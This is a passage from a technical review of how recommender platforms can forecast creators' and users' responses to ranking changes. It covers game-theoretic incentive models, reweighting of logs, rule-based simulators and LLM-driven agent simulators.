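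Extra exposure can also motivate creators who would have stayed anyway. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026), a creator's payoff is the value of the attention they receive minus their effort, and quality is ability multiplied by effort. A larger audience makes more effort worthwhile, and better content attracts more attention, which the platform can sell to advertisers or direct to other creators. The most profitable algorithm shows some viewers content that isn't worth their time, because the exposure gets the creators of that content to work harder.

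The same algorithm produces what Chen and colleagues call an attention cliff. Creators below a certain ability get no attention, while those just above it get a substantial amount. If advertising becomes more lucrative, viewers' attention becomes too valuable to use as an incentive, so the platform pays its most able creators money instead and its recommendations become more relevant. This analysis works out which ranking policy a profit-seeking platform would choose, whereas an audit starts from a given policy. It could therefore help an auditor guess what the platform will do after creators have responded.

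### How often to post

A creator with a settled subject can still decide to post daily or monthly. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, written partly at Meta, fix each creator's niche and let them choose only a number of posts, x. If w is a user's score for a creator, then

payoff of creator i = sum over users of [xᵢ·exp(wᵢ/τ) ÷ (x₁·exp(w₁/τ) + … + xₙ·exp(wₙ/τ))] − cost of xᵢ posts

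The fraction is the exposure game's softmax with each creator counted once per post.

For a single group of identical users, Yao and colleagues prove that raising τ always lowers satisfaction, because users see more from creators they like less. They also prove that raising τ increases the total number of posts if τ starts low enough.

Suppose 100 identical users score creator A at 1 and creator B at 0, and a post costs as much as one user's attention is worth. When τ is so high that scores hardly count, each creator makes 25 posts and A gets half the attention. At τ = 1 they make about 20 posts each and A gets 73%. At τ = 1/3 they make 4.5 each and A gets 95%. A precise recommender (low τ) gives neither creator much reason to make another post, because A gets nearly all the attention with a few posts and B would get little even with many.

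The researchers then searched for the τ that maximised satisfaction plus half the number of posts. The resulting policy scored more than 20% higher than one that almost always showed the top match. The gain depends on that extreme baseline and on counting a post as worth half a unit of satisfaction, a weight the platform has to choose because it can't be derived from the model. The search also gave more exploration to users with broad tastes, who lose the least from it.

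### Effort while the platform is learning

So far the recommender has known how good each item is. In practice it learns from feedback, and creators can take advantage of the delay. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, let creators choose a level of effort in every round, before the platform has seen the new item. A creator's payoff is

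sum over rounds t of δ^t × (1 if recommended, otherwise 0, minus effort^k)

where δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a creator values the next round compared with this one.

Good work brings no reward until the algorithm has noticed it. Standard learning algorithms make smaller and smaller updates as data accumulate, so one good video has less and less influence on future recommendations. For a common algorithm called Hedge, far from the final round, Hu and colleagues prove that

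effort ≤ [η × (1 − g) × δ/(1 − δ)]^(1/(k−1))

where η is the size of the update and g is the share of recommendations made at random. With k = 2, δ = 0.9 and g = 10%, the ceiling on effort is 0.81 when η is 0.1 and 0.081 when η is 0.01. If η shrinks with the square root of time, as it often does in theory, the platform reaches those two values at rounds 100 and 10,000.

The proposed remedy is to permanently stop recommending any creator whose content falls below a set quality threshold. With ten creators and the same values of k and δ, a threshold just under 0.3 sustains effort until the last round. A higher threshold would backfire because creators would rather accept the ban than do the work. The remedy assumes that the platform can see the quality of every item after each round, including items it didn't recommend. The analysis also assumes that creators plan all their content at the start,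 so they can't react to a lucky hit or a bad month.

### Clickbait

On a platform that ranks by engagement, creators have a cheaper option than effort. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, give each item two ingredients, both of which raise engagement. In their simplest case,

creator's payoff = chance of being recommended − (quality + c × clickbait)

user's benefit = quality − clickbait/t + α

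Here c is between 0 and 1, so clickbait takes less effort than quality. The user's tolerance for clickbait is t, and α is the benefit to the user of an item made with no effort. The platform recommends the item with the highest sum of quality and clickbait among those whose benefit to the user isn't negative, since users won't watch the others.

Clickbait and quality should therefore rise together, because a creator adds as much clickbait as users will tolerate, and users tolerate more of it in a better video. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in posts that 1,730 Twitter users had rated from their feeds in a survey, with the author's anger as the measure of clickbait and the number of likes as the measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is thin support, because likes are also a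 form of engagement, and people may like a post for its anger rather than its quality.

The model also implies that the quality of what people watch falls when clickbait takes more effort to make. Suppose there are two creators, t is 1 and α is 0. Each creator then matches every unit of quality with a unit of clickbait. If clickbait takes no effort, the winning video has an average quality of 0.67. If it takes half as much effort as quality, creators must divert some effort to it, and the average falls to 0.44. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing the ranking formula might raise quality, since creators would need less effort to work out how to game it.

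Users can be worse off with engagement ranking than with random recommendations. If all users are alike and α is positive, random recommendations give creators no reason to add clickbait or quality, and users get a benefit of α. Under engagement ranking with free clickbait, creators add clickbait until watching is barely worthwhile, and users' benefit falls to zero. With two types of user, either policy can be better for users.

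### How the equilibria are found

Researchers can solve some of these games with algebra, but larger ones require a numerical search. Yao and colleagues have an easy case, because their game always has exactly one equilibrium and standard methods are guaranteed to reach it. Most games have no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues, whose work on regularisation uses a variant of the exposure game, rely on local better-response dynamics, which in outline work like this:

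1. Start each creator at the embedding of an existing item.
2. Pick a creator and try a small change to their item.
3. Recalculate that creator's reward while everyone else stays put. Keep the change if the reward has gone up, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with other creators until no change helps or the steps run out.

Wang and colleagues ran 1,500 steps with ten creators and measured users' welfare at the last step. Like the exposure audit's own test, this search can miss a large change that would be profitable for a creator. Some games also never settle. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' game, two tied creators each gain by making a slightly better item, so they keep improving their items until the cost exceeds the reward. One then switches to an item that costs little to make, and the cycle repeats. An auditor should therefore check whether the outcome is still changing at the end of the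 run.

The experiments in these papers are simulations, so they test the mathematics but not how real creators behave. Yao and colleagues, for example, took 1,000 users' tastes and 200 films from MovieLens, treated each film as a creator, and drew the creators' costs at random. Total posting fell as recommendations became more precise. This extends their theorem from one group of identical users to a varied population, but it cannot show that real creators would post less, because the simulated ones follow the payoff formula by construction. Likewise, the surviving creators in Mladenov and colleagues' simulations obey an exit rule that the researchers wrote. Yao and colleagues do cite field evidence that creators who get more views post more.

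### One setting, several predictions

Suppose a platform plans to increase exploration, and the auditor tries each model in turn.

| Model | What creators choose | Predicted effect of more exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure game | Topic | More uniform content |
| Yao and colleagues | Number of posts | More posts, if τ starts low; poorer matches |
| Mladenov and colleagues | Whether to stay | Depends on who is close to leaving |
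| Hu and colleagues | Effort | A lower ceiling on effort |
| Immorlica and colleagues | Quality and clickbait | With fully random recommendations, no clickbait and minimal quality |

The third row needs a calculation because Mladenov and colleagues' basic model has no temperature. With 90 cooking fans, 10 football fans and one creator for each subject, the football creator gets 10 views at τ = 0.1 and about 31 at τ = 1. If that creator needs 30 views to continue, the extra exploration at τ = 1 is enough to make them stay. But the cooking creator drops from 90 views to about 69, and would leave if they needed 70.

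The first two rows concern different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other, even though one prediction sounds bad for the supply of content and the other good. The exposure game describes what the items are like and fixes how many there are, while Yao and colleagues count the items and fix what each creator makes. They sometimes describe their result in terms of the richness or diversity of content, but the quantity in their theorem is the number of posts. A platform could easily get both effects at once and end up with twice as many videos that are all much the same.

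The two effects might reinforce each other. In the example with 100 identical users, creators post most when users like them equally. If more exploration pushes creators towards the same content, it makes them equally appealing, which gives each more to gain from another post. Neither model establishes this, because creators cannot choose both topic and quantity in either one.

### Reporting what survives

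An auditor can run several models of the creator with the same user embeddings, under both the old policy and the new one, and record the same outcomes each time: the variety of content, the number of posts, departures, quality, and how well the policy serves the majority and the minority. Where a model fixes an outcome by assumption, the auditor should leave that entry blank. For example, the exposure game assumes a constant number of items, so it provides no evidence that supply won't fall.

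The auditor also needs to vary the numbers within each model, such as production costs and exit thresholds. Wang and colleagues did much of this for their finding that platforms should regularise less when creators compete. They used four rules for rewarding creators, and in supplementary tests they also changed the number of creators, the dataset and the way they derived the embeddings. Competition lowered the best level of regularisation in 30 of the 32 supplementary comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two. However, it made no clear difference in a synthetic market where everyone preferred niche content. All the tests also assumed that creators can change topic freely and never leave.

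Few predictions about exploration hold in every model. The prediction that content will become more uniform holds if creators can switch topics easily. The prediction that creators will post more may fail if the change drives out the large ones, and the prediction that users will be less satisfied fails in some versions of the clickbait model. The auditor can report each prediction with its conditions and name a measurement that would show which conditions hold, such as how often creators on this platform change subject.

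One conclusion does hold up well: the policy that looks best on today's content may not be the best once creators respond. Mladenov and colleagues reach it by modeling creators who leave, Wang and colleagues by modeling creators who change topics, and Immorlica and colleagues by modeling creators who use clickbait. In the clickbait model, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when users differ enough in their tolerance for clickbait.

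Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them share the exposure game's assumption that creators are rational and well informed. If real creators mainly copy whatever went viral last week, all the models could make the same wrong prediction.

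## Simulators built from rules and from logged behaviour

Game-theoretic models start from an assumption about what creators want, but a platform can start from its logs instead. The simplest forecast reweights people's past reactions to match a new ranking policy. Simulators generate reactions that aren't in the logs, and a few of them simulate creators as well as users.

### Reweighting old logs

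Suppose the old policy put a certain post at the top of a feed with probability 0.1, and the new policy would do so with probability 0.3. The post would appear three times as often, so an analyst counts each logged click on it three times. This is inverse-propensity scoring, named after the old policy's probability of showing an item (its propensity), by which the analyst divides. It is the basic method of off-policy estimation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. For n logged recommendations,

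estimated reward = (1/n) × sum over all n of [reward × new probability of showing that item to that user ÷ old probability]

where the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 visits, a post about buses appeared 100 times and got 5 clicks, and a recipe appeared 900 times and got 90, for a click rate of 9.5%. If the new policy shows the bus post 30% of the time and the recipe 70%, each bus click counts three times and each recipe click counts 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, times. The weighted total is 15 + 70 = 85 clicks, so the forecast click rate is 8.5%.

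This estimate is right on average if people react to each item as they did before and the old policy had some chance of showing everything the new one shows. An item that the old policy never showed has no clicks to multiply, and an item that it showed very rarely can make the estimate far too high. In *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, a position paper mostly from the advertising company Criteo, Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) imagine a system with just over a million items and 1,000 kinds of user. The old policy shows its top-ranked item 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. For each kind of user, the log holds a million recommendations, of which 10,000 were random, so hardly any of the other items appeared more than once. About 100 of them got a click. Each had a one-in-100-million chance of appearing, so for a new policy that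 always shows one of these items, its single click counts 100 million times. Averaged over the million recommendations, that gives an estimate of 100 clicks per recommendation, a click rate of 10,000%.

Analysts can cap the weights to avoid impossible results, but then the cap determines whether an item with one click from one view beats the current system. Lists are harder to evaluate because the method needs exact matches between them, and 1,000 posts can fill five places in nearly a thousand trillion ways. In their YouTube work, Chen, Beutel and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that only one item in a list has a lasting effect. Aouali and colleagues compare that to giving a patient several drugs and crediting the result to one of them, though they say the assumption may be useful.

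No choice of weights can account for the new videos creators will make in response to the change, because the log contains no reactions to videos that don't exist yet. The formula also holds people's reactions fixed, so if users would get tired of bus complaints after a month of seeing more of them, the forecast would miss that.

### How a simulator works

*Multiversal Simulacra* (Ekstrand, 2021) places logged data and simulations on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from a fixed set of logged data, through data that a researcher has resampled to change one feature and synthetic data from a model, to a full simulation in which users and recommender keep responding to each other. Researchers gain control over the conditions as they move along the spectrum, but the link to observed behaviour weakens.

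A full simulation repeats a cycle of steps. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source toolkit from Google for building such simulations, and the first three steps below come from one of its examples.

1. **User state.** Each simulated user has a list of numbers, S, that represents their interests. It starts at random.

2. **Choice rule.** The user picks one item from a list. The chance of picking an item with embedding F is proportional to exp(−distance between F and S), so closer items are more likely.

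3. **State update.** The chosen item changes the user's interests:

   new S = old S + λ × q × (F − old S) + random noise

Here q is the item's quality, from −1 to 1, which the user learns only after choosing the item, and λ is how easily the user's interests shift.

4. **Item supply.** Creators add new items, or the stock stays fixed.

5. **Retraining.** The recommender learns from the latest choices and produces new lists.

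For example, a user at (0.8, 0.6), who leans towards cooking, might be offered a cooking video at (1, 0) and a football video at (0, 1). The distances are 0.63 and 0.89, so they have a 43% chance of choosing football. If they choose it, the video's quality is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, then without noise their interests move a tenth of the way towards football, to (0.72, 0.64). Their chance of choosing football next time rises to 47%. If the quality had been −0.5, their interests would have moved away from football and the chance would have fallen to 40%.

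For the fourth step, Mladenov and colleagues used a simplified version of their 2020 model of creators who leave. In this version, creators stay but post more when people have recently chosen their items and less when people haven't. With 2,000 users, 80 creators and 400 items per period, a policy that always showed the closest matches gave users an average total satisfaction of 130.77 over 300 periods. A moderate boost for creators with below-average engagement raised this by 23%, to 161.34. Bigger boosts did worse because they showed people content they didn't care for. The simulated recommender has exact data on everyone's interests, which no real recommender has.

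Developers can set the numbers in these rules by hand or fit them to logs. In another example, RecSim NG generated choices from simulated users, hid the users' interests and sensitivity, and recovered them from the choices. But the fitted model had the same form as the model that produced the data. The form of real people's behaviour isn't known, so a platform could fit the wrong rules closely to its logs without noticing.

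KuaiSim is a simulator fitted to logs from the short-video app Kuaishou. It generates clicks, long views, likes, comments, follows, shares and dislikes, and determines when a user ends the session. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that clicks in KuaiSim varied little from one user to another, while likes depended more on a user's preferences. A team that used its clicks to test a more personal feed might see no benefit only because the simulated users click on much the same things.

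### Creators who post more, change topic or leave

Most of these tools focus on users. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) note in *T-RECS* that most simulation research had left out how creators adapt and what happens to them. Their Python package, also called T-RECS, has a separate component for creators who supply new items during a run.

Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, went further and gave simulated creators three responses at once. In each round, a creator's feedback is

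feedback = μ + a × number of recommendations + b × total enjoyment of the users who got them

where μ is negative, so a creator whom the system ignores gets unhappier. The creator's satisfaction is a function of all feedback so far. When satisfaction rises, the creator makes more items, in proportion to the rise. When it drops below a threshold, the creator leaves. Meanwhile the creator's choice of topic moves towards whatever users have enjoyed.

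The researchers trained recommenders to maximise a weighted mix of users' enjoyment and creators' benefit from being recommended. The simulation had 50 users and 10 creators, each starting with 20 items, and ran for 20 rounds.

The results depended on the curve that converts feedback into satisfaction. Zhan and colleagues first used a logarithm, so extra attention matters less to creators who already have plenty. Going from 10 units of feedback to 11 adds 0.095 to satisfaction, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds 0.001. A recommender that valued creators' satisfaction therefore favoured less established creators, and more creators stayed. Users lost little when the weight on creators was 0.6 or lower, and at some weights they did better than under a recommender that considered only users.

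When satisfaction rose in a straight line instead of logarithmically, every creator gained equally from a recommendation, and the weight on creators made almost no difference. In a third version, satisfaction still rose in a straight line, but faster for half of the creators. The recommender favoured that half. Creators' total satisfaction went up, but fewer creators remained.

An auditor could predict that the same policy would keep creators or drive them out, depending on the curve used. Zhan and colleagues chose a curve with diminishing returns because these are common in real life, but a platform would have to measure its own. The simulation also has no newcomers, so the number of creators cannot rise.

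| Simulator | What users do | What creators do |
|---|---|---|
| RecSim NG | Whatever the developer specifies | Whatever the developer specifies; in the example, post more or less |
| T-RECS | Choose items under various rules | Supply new items |
| Zhan and colleagues | Enjoy items; interests shift | Post more, change topic, leave |
| RecLab | Rate or choose items; tastes may shift | Nothing; the stock is fixed |
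| KuaiSim | Click, like, comment, leave and so on | Nothing |

### Testing offline metrics in simulated worlds

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) introduced the RecLab simulator in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* They wanted to know whether scores calculated from old data identify the recommenders that users will like. They deployed eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, which avoided having to deploy every candidate, good or bad, on a real platform.

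In the larger environments, which had 1,000 users and 1,700 items, they collected 100,000 ratings from randomly chosen pairs of users and items. They tuned each recommender on these data and calculated two offline scores: RMSE, which measures the typical error in predicted ratings, and nDCG, which measures how near the top of the ranking a user's favourite items are. Each recommender then recommended items to 200 users at a time, observed their ratings and retrained on all the ratings so far, until it had 200,000. They ran this ten times for each recommender and compared the offline scores with the average rating that users gave.

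Both scores predicted users' ratings in all six environments, but beyond a certain point a better nDCG brought only a small improvement in ratings.

The exceptions are more useful to an auditor. In one environment, users came to like a topic more each time they saw it, but got bored if they saw it too often in a short period. A recommender that showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings had almost the same nDCG as one that picked at random, but it earned much better ratings over time. It had pushed everyone towards the same few topics, and the average liking for two of them rose from about 3 out of 5 to more than 4.5. When Krauth and colleagues reran the test with fixed tastes, this recommender did no better than the random one. The offline score didn't reflect the change in users' tastes, and that change raised the average rating, which made the recommender look successful.

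Another recommender, AutoRec, was barely better than random at first but caught up with the best once it had trained on reactions to its own recommendations, so anyone relying on a short test would have rejected it.

Krauth and colleagues also tried adding exploration when the recommenders started with only 1,000 ratings. It always improved predictions across all users and items. But for one of the two algorithms they tested, more randomness led to lower ratings from users.

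Aouali and colleagues are much more critical of offline scores, which they say correlate too poorly with live experiments. The two positions are compatible, because the simulated test was unusually favourable to the scores. Its initial ratings came from random pairs, whereas a real log over-represents whatever the old policy tended to show. Krauth and colleagues warn that success in simulation doesn't guarantee success on a platform, but they regard failure in simulation as strong evidence against a recommender. That second claim is reasonable for a general-purpose algorithm that fails in a simple simulated world, but weaker for a policy designed for some feature of real users that the simulator leaves out.

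### Forecasting changes in taste

A platform would want to know before release whether a policy could raise its ratings by changing what people like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this from logs.

The platform trains a model on sequences of the lists it showed each user and the items they chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed choice rule converts these into a prediction of their next choice. To test a new policy, the platform uses the policy to generate a list for a user, draws a choice from the model, adds both to the history, and repeats. It runs many of these simulations to estimate where users' preferences would end up under each policy.

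Deciding whether a shift in preferences is bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues compare it with two benchmarks they consider fairly safe. One is no change at all, and the other is how preferences would evolve if users saw random items, which stands in for having no recommender. They then estimate how much someone with the benchmark preferences would value the items people choose under the new policy. If that value is low, the policy has led people to like things they would not otherwise have valued.

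They tested the method on simulated users, since nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. The users followed a model from economics in which people drift towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In some regions of taste, users chose more predictably, which gave a recommender that planned ahead a reason to push people there. With full knowledge of how these users worked, the policies scored as follows:

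| Policy | Value to users as they became | Value by their initial tastes | Value by tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises engagement now | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises engagement over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Also rewards the two benchmarks, over time | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second policy looks best by the usual measure, but its users ended up choosing things that were worth nothing to them by their original tastes. The third policy avoided this but had 30% less engagement. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a platform might disagree.

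A real platform would have to rely on a learned model, so the researchers repeated the exercise with one trained on logs of 10 choices per user. It predicted a combined score of 7.17 for the long-term engagement policy, whose true score was 3.36, and 15.15 for the policy with the benchmarks, whose true score was 15.52. The model ranked the two policies correctly but badly underestimated the harm from the long-term engagement policy, which most needed an audit.

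The method needs logs from a variety of past policies, because a new policy creates histories unlike the old ones. It also needs a roughly correct choice rule. Carroll and colleagues found that a worse rule led to worse predictions of users' choices. A platform can observe those choices, so it could use the prediction errors to improve the rule. The random benchmark is a harder problem because it depends on the platform's mix of videos. If half of them are about football, a random feed is half football, and the tastes it would produce aren't especially natural. The mix is also likely to change as creators respond, which the method isn't designed to predict.

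### One line of code

Simulation studies often disagree about how recommenders affect people, and it can be hard to find out why. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined four studies of filter bubbles, in which users see an ever narrower range of content. Two attributed the narrowing to the recommender's feedback loop and two to users' own behaviour. One of the latter two found that recommendations could prevent it.

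Some of the studies measured how varied one user's choices were over time, and others measured how much different users' choices overlapped. Each user's choices can become more varied while different users' choices become more alike. If a cooking fan and a football fan both start getting an even mix of cooking and football, each sees more variety than before, but both now see the same things. One of the studies that had attributed the problem to users also measured overlap between users and found, like the studies on the other side, that recommendations increase it. Winecoff and colleagues could not reconcile the remaining differences in findings because the studies varied in so many other ways, including how users chose and how the recommender worked.

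Winecoff and colleagues also tried to reproduce two published simulations. Both papers described their methods in detail, yet the work took months of trial and error. One of the papers, by Chaney and colleagues, measured how similar the choices of like-minded users became. Winecoff and colleagues assumed that "like-minded" referred to users' true preferences, but Chaney and colleagues had paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their preferences. Both definitions are reasonable, and the two versions of the code differed by one line in hundreds. With the original line, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal recommender would, but with the other line, two of the main algorithms made them less alike.

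Winecoff and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a few core measures and report them in every study, even when they also introduce a new one. They also recommend publishing methods and software openly and using standard implementations, so that two studies of the same thing run the same code. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies and found that researchers had built their own software for 12 of them. The same Princeton group developed T-RECS partly to address this.

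Shared software would make studies easier to compare, but it could also spread the same unrealistic assumption to all of them. Ekstrand suggests rerunning a simulation over a range of assumptions to see how the results change. In Zhan and colleagues' simulation, for example, a researcher could vary the creators' satisfaction curve gradually from a logarithm to a straight line and find where creators start to leave.

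A more basic difficulty with using this research to forecast is that most of the simulations above can only establish that an effect is possible. Winecoff and colleagues distinguish two kinds of simulation. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and used it to test a proposed dam. The model predicted that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do serious ecological damage. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, by contrast, does not resemble any actual city. It shows that a simple preference about one's neighbours is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods. Most of the simulations above are closer to Schelling's model, but a pre-deployment audit needs one calibrated to the platform, as the Corps' model was to the bay.

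### Where simulation helps a company

Bernardi and colleagues at Booking.com say simulators can help a company find weaknesses in its current system, as well as test new ones before a live experiment. A team could, for instance, lengthen the delay before bookings reach the recommender's training data and see how well the recommender still performs. Reweighted logs are awkward to use for this, because each such change requires a new statistical model.

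Developers had to choose between simulators they could customise and simulators built on real data. The original RecSim let them model almost any behaviour, but they had to write most of it themselves, so a complex system was hard to reproduce. MARS-Gym used a company's own production data but didn't let developers change the simulation's parameters. Tools that replay logs also reproduce the bias of the recommender that generated the logs. Most tools also required teams to rewrite their recommender to run inside the simulator, which takes time and means they may test something slightly different from what they release.

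They propose three principles. The simulation should run the same recommender code as production. Developers should specify only their assumptions and the change they want to test, and the platform should infer as much of the rest as possible from real data. The platform should also keep reality, assumptions and changes separate, so that everyone can see which is which. This last principle would also help an outside auditor, who could challenge one assumption and ask for a rerun.

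Aouali and colleagues describe a less demanding use of simulators, in which a company runs a learning algorithm in many artificial worlds to check that it can find a pattern when there is one, much as programmers test software, and then trains it on real logs. They also consider a simulator accurate enough that a company could directly deploy the algorithm that performs best in it, but think this is probably too idealistic. They point out that the company would need to know how accurate the simulator is to use it this way.

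### Tools since 2021

The early toolkits are still in use, despite continuing complaints about their simulated users. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the user models in RecLab, RecSim and RecSim NG as "overly simplistic". Some researchers have since replaced the choice rule with a large language model that acts as the user.

Other papers keep the rules but apply them to narrower questions. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses simulated users to compare ways of asking people about their preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* rewrites the part of KuaiSim that determines when a user leaves, so that good recommendations keep the user watching longer.

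A newer simulator, SMORES, allows users to choose different recommenders. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) used it in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* to study a market with one general recommender and one for a niche, such as romance films. Users consider switching when their satisfaction falls too low. Earlier work with SMORES had found that having a choice of recommenders helped niche users and the creators who serve them, with little harm to anyone else. The new study examines what happens if users can take their viewing history with them, and if the old recommender has to delete its copy. The effect on users varied with the recommendation algorithm.

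SMORES counts the clicks that each creator receives, so it can estimate who would gain or lose from a change. But the items come from existing datasets of films, books and games, and a studio that loses its audience in the simulation keeps offering the same films.

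## Simulated users and creators driven by language models

Developers can test a new headline or button in a rule-based simulator only after deciding how to represent each as numbers, whereas a language model can read the headline itself. An LLM agent is a simulated person whose actions are chosen by a large language model, given a profile and a memory. Researchers first used these agents to simulate viewers and shoppers, and more recently creators.

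### From a viewing history to a simulated person

In *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) built Agent4Rec, an early simulator of this kind. Each of its 1,000 agents represents one real user of MovieLens or another public dataset. To profile each user, the researchers drew 25 items at random from the user's history, labelled those rated 3 or more as liked and the rest as disliked, and had ChatGPT summarise the user's tastes.

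They then calculated three traits from the same records: how many items each user had rated, how far the user's ratings differed from everyone else's, and how many genres the rated items covered. They sorted users into three tiers on each trait and gave every agent in a tier the same description, such as "Occasional Viewer". The researchers left out name, age, gender and occupation, partly for privacy and partly because they thought viewing history was a good enough guide to taste.

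The agent's memory records what the recommender showed, what the agent did, and feelings such as satisfaction and fatigue. After a set number of actions, the language model reviews this record and updates the feelings.

SimUSER, a 2025 design, instead has the language model propose several personas, score each for consistency with the user's history, and keep the best. It also stores the links between users and items as a graph and lets agents look at thumbnails. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) choose personas the same way in their newer simulator, ContextSim, described in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*. Their personas include an age, an occupation and five personality scores, all of which the model has to guess from the user's past choices. Their main addition is to simulate each agent's daily life, so that it opens the app at a certain time, in a certain place and for a reason.

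### One evening with a simulated film fan

Suppose a ContextSim agent represents someone who loved *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*. A separate module has written the agent's schedule in half-hour slots, taking account of the weather and the day of the week. On Thursday at eight the agent is at home, a little tired, with the evening free, and wants a film. The session runs as a loop:

1. The simulator writes out a page of recommendations as text. The agent's circumstances come first, and then each film has a title, a rating and a short summary.
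2. The agent marks each film "watch" or "skip" after comparing it with the profile, the memory and the circumstances. *Interstellar* gets a "watch" for its science-fiction themes, and a courtroom drama gets a "skip".
3. The agent estimates how tired, curious and bored it is.
4. It picks one action from a fixed list (next page, previous page, click on a film, search, rate or exit) and writes down a reason. Here it clicks on *Interstellar*.
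5. The simulator carries out the action, which in this case brings up a longer description, and adds the event and a short reflection to the memory.

The agent might then rate the film, look at one more page, select nothing and leave. The simulator then prompts it for a satisfaction score from 1 to 10 and a reason for the score. Developers compare two ranking policies by running the same agents through both and checking how the clicks, pages visited and satisfaction scores differ.

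ContextSim's decisions come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers gave a language model users' real actions alongside the alternatives, had it write a reason for each real choice, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on those reasons. They argue that a model only told to act as a certain kind of person tends to exaggerate the traits it was given.

The schedule mostly helps to predict when people use the recommender. In the MovieLens records, Bougie and colleagues measured a click-through rate of 0.11 in the morning and 0.35 in the evening. Agent4Rec and SimUSER produced 0.25 at all hours, while ContextSim produced 0.16 in the morning and 0.37 in the evening. Without the daily-life module, ContextSim's correlation with real timing fell from 0.94 to 0.31, but the typical error in its predicted ratings rose only from 0.45 to 0.49 stars. The schedule would therefore help an auditor more in testing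 a change to notifications than a change to ranking weights.

### Creators who see only their own figures

Unlike creators in the exposure game, real creators don't know what every user wants. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes the uncertainty a creator usually faces when an item gets little engagement. The cause could be that nobody wants that kind of content, that the item was poor, or that too many others had made the same thing. The platform has the data to tell these apart, but the creator may not.

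CreAgent, which simulates YouTube, gives this disadvantage to its LLM creators. The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) places CreAgent in the most ambitious class of simulation, where whole populations interact with a platform over long periods. *Enhancing Long-Term Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used CreAgent to test whether a company could change what creators make by advising them.

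The simulation has 50 creators and 100 users, with starting data from YouTube or Amazon's video-game store. In each round, every active creator looks at the clicks on their own past items, picks a genre and makes a new item. Creators cannot see what the others are making. The platform then recommends items, and users click or skip. Creators leave after ten rounds in a row without a click.

The researchers tested two published methods, P-MMF and FairRec, that re-rank items to give smaller creators more exposure. They compared these with changing creators' rewards, and with leaving the ranking alone and sending each creator a suggestion, such as "make the genre that currently gets the most clicks". Their own method, LoRe, learns by trial and error which genre to suggest to each creator, given what all the creators made in the last round.

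| What the platform does | Clicks per round, YouTube data | Clicks per round, Amazon data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101.2 | 29.6 |
| Re-ranks with P-MMF | 101.6 | 47.8 |
| Re-ranks with FairRec | 97.2 | 38.9 |
| Changes rewards | 110.9 | 47.4 |
| Suggests the most-clicked genre to all | 104.9 | 60.1 |
| Sends learned suggestions (LoRe) | 127.1 | 81.4 |

On the YouTube data, re-ranking did no better than doing nothing. Every method helped on the Amazon data, where a large share of users favour a single genre. LoRe performed best on both datasets. It also increased the variety of items on the Amazon data, from the equivalent of about six equally common genres to about eleven.

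If creators work from partial information, their response to a new ranking policy depends partly on what the platform tells them. Two platforms could make the same change and get different content from their creators because one has a better analytics page. A pre-deployment audit of the ranking alone would not detect this effect.

The size of LoRe's advantage is harder to trust, because the LLM creators receive the advice as part of their instructions, and developers train language models to follow instructions. A real YouTuber may ignore a message about trending genres. Zhao and colleagues tried to address this with rule-based creators who follow advice with a certain probability. They drew the starting probabilities from bell curves centred on 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and LoRe did almost equally well each time. But the curves were so wide that they are nearly flat once cut off at 0 and 1. The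 average probabilities work out at about 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, so the test hardly varied how much the creators trusted the advice.

These experiments start from real channels, but all the comparisons are made inside the simulation. A stricter check would give each agent a channel's history up to some date and compare the genres the agent picks next with what the channel actually uploaded.

### A short-video platform in four parts

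Each decision by an LLM agent takes time and money. Bougie and colleagues estimate that 1,000 interactions in ContextSim take 1.3 hours on four graphics processors and cost $13 to $16. At that rate, simulating a million interactions, which a short-video app produces very quickly, would cost at least $13,000.

*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses language models sparingly in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a working system. The twin has separate parts for users, videos, encounters and the platform. It builds on OASIS, a simulator that can hold up to a million agents.

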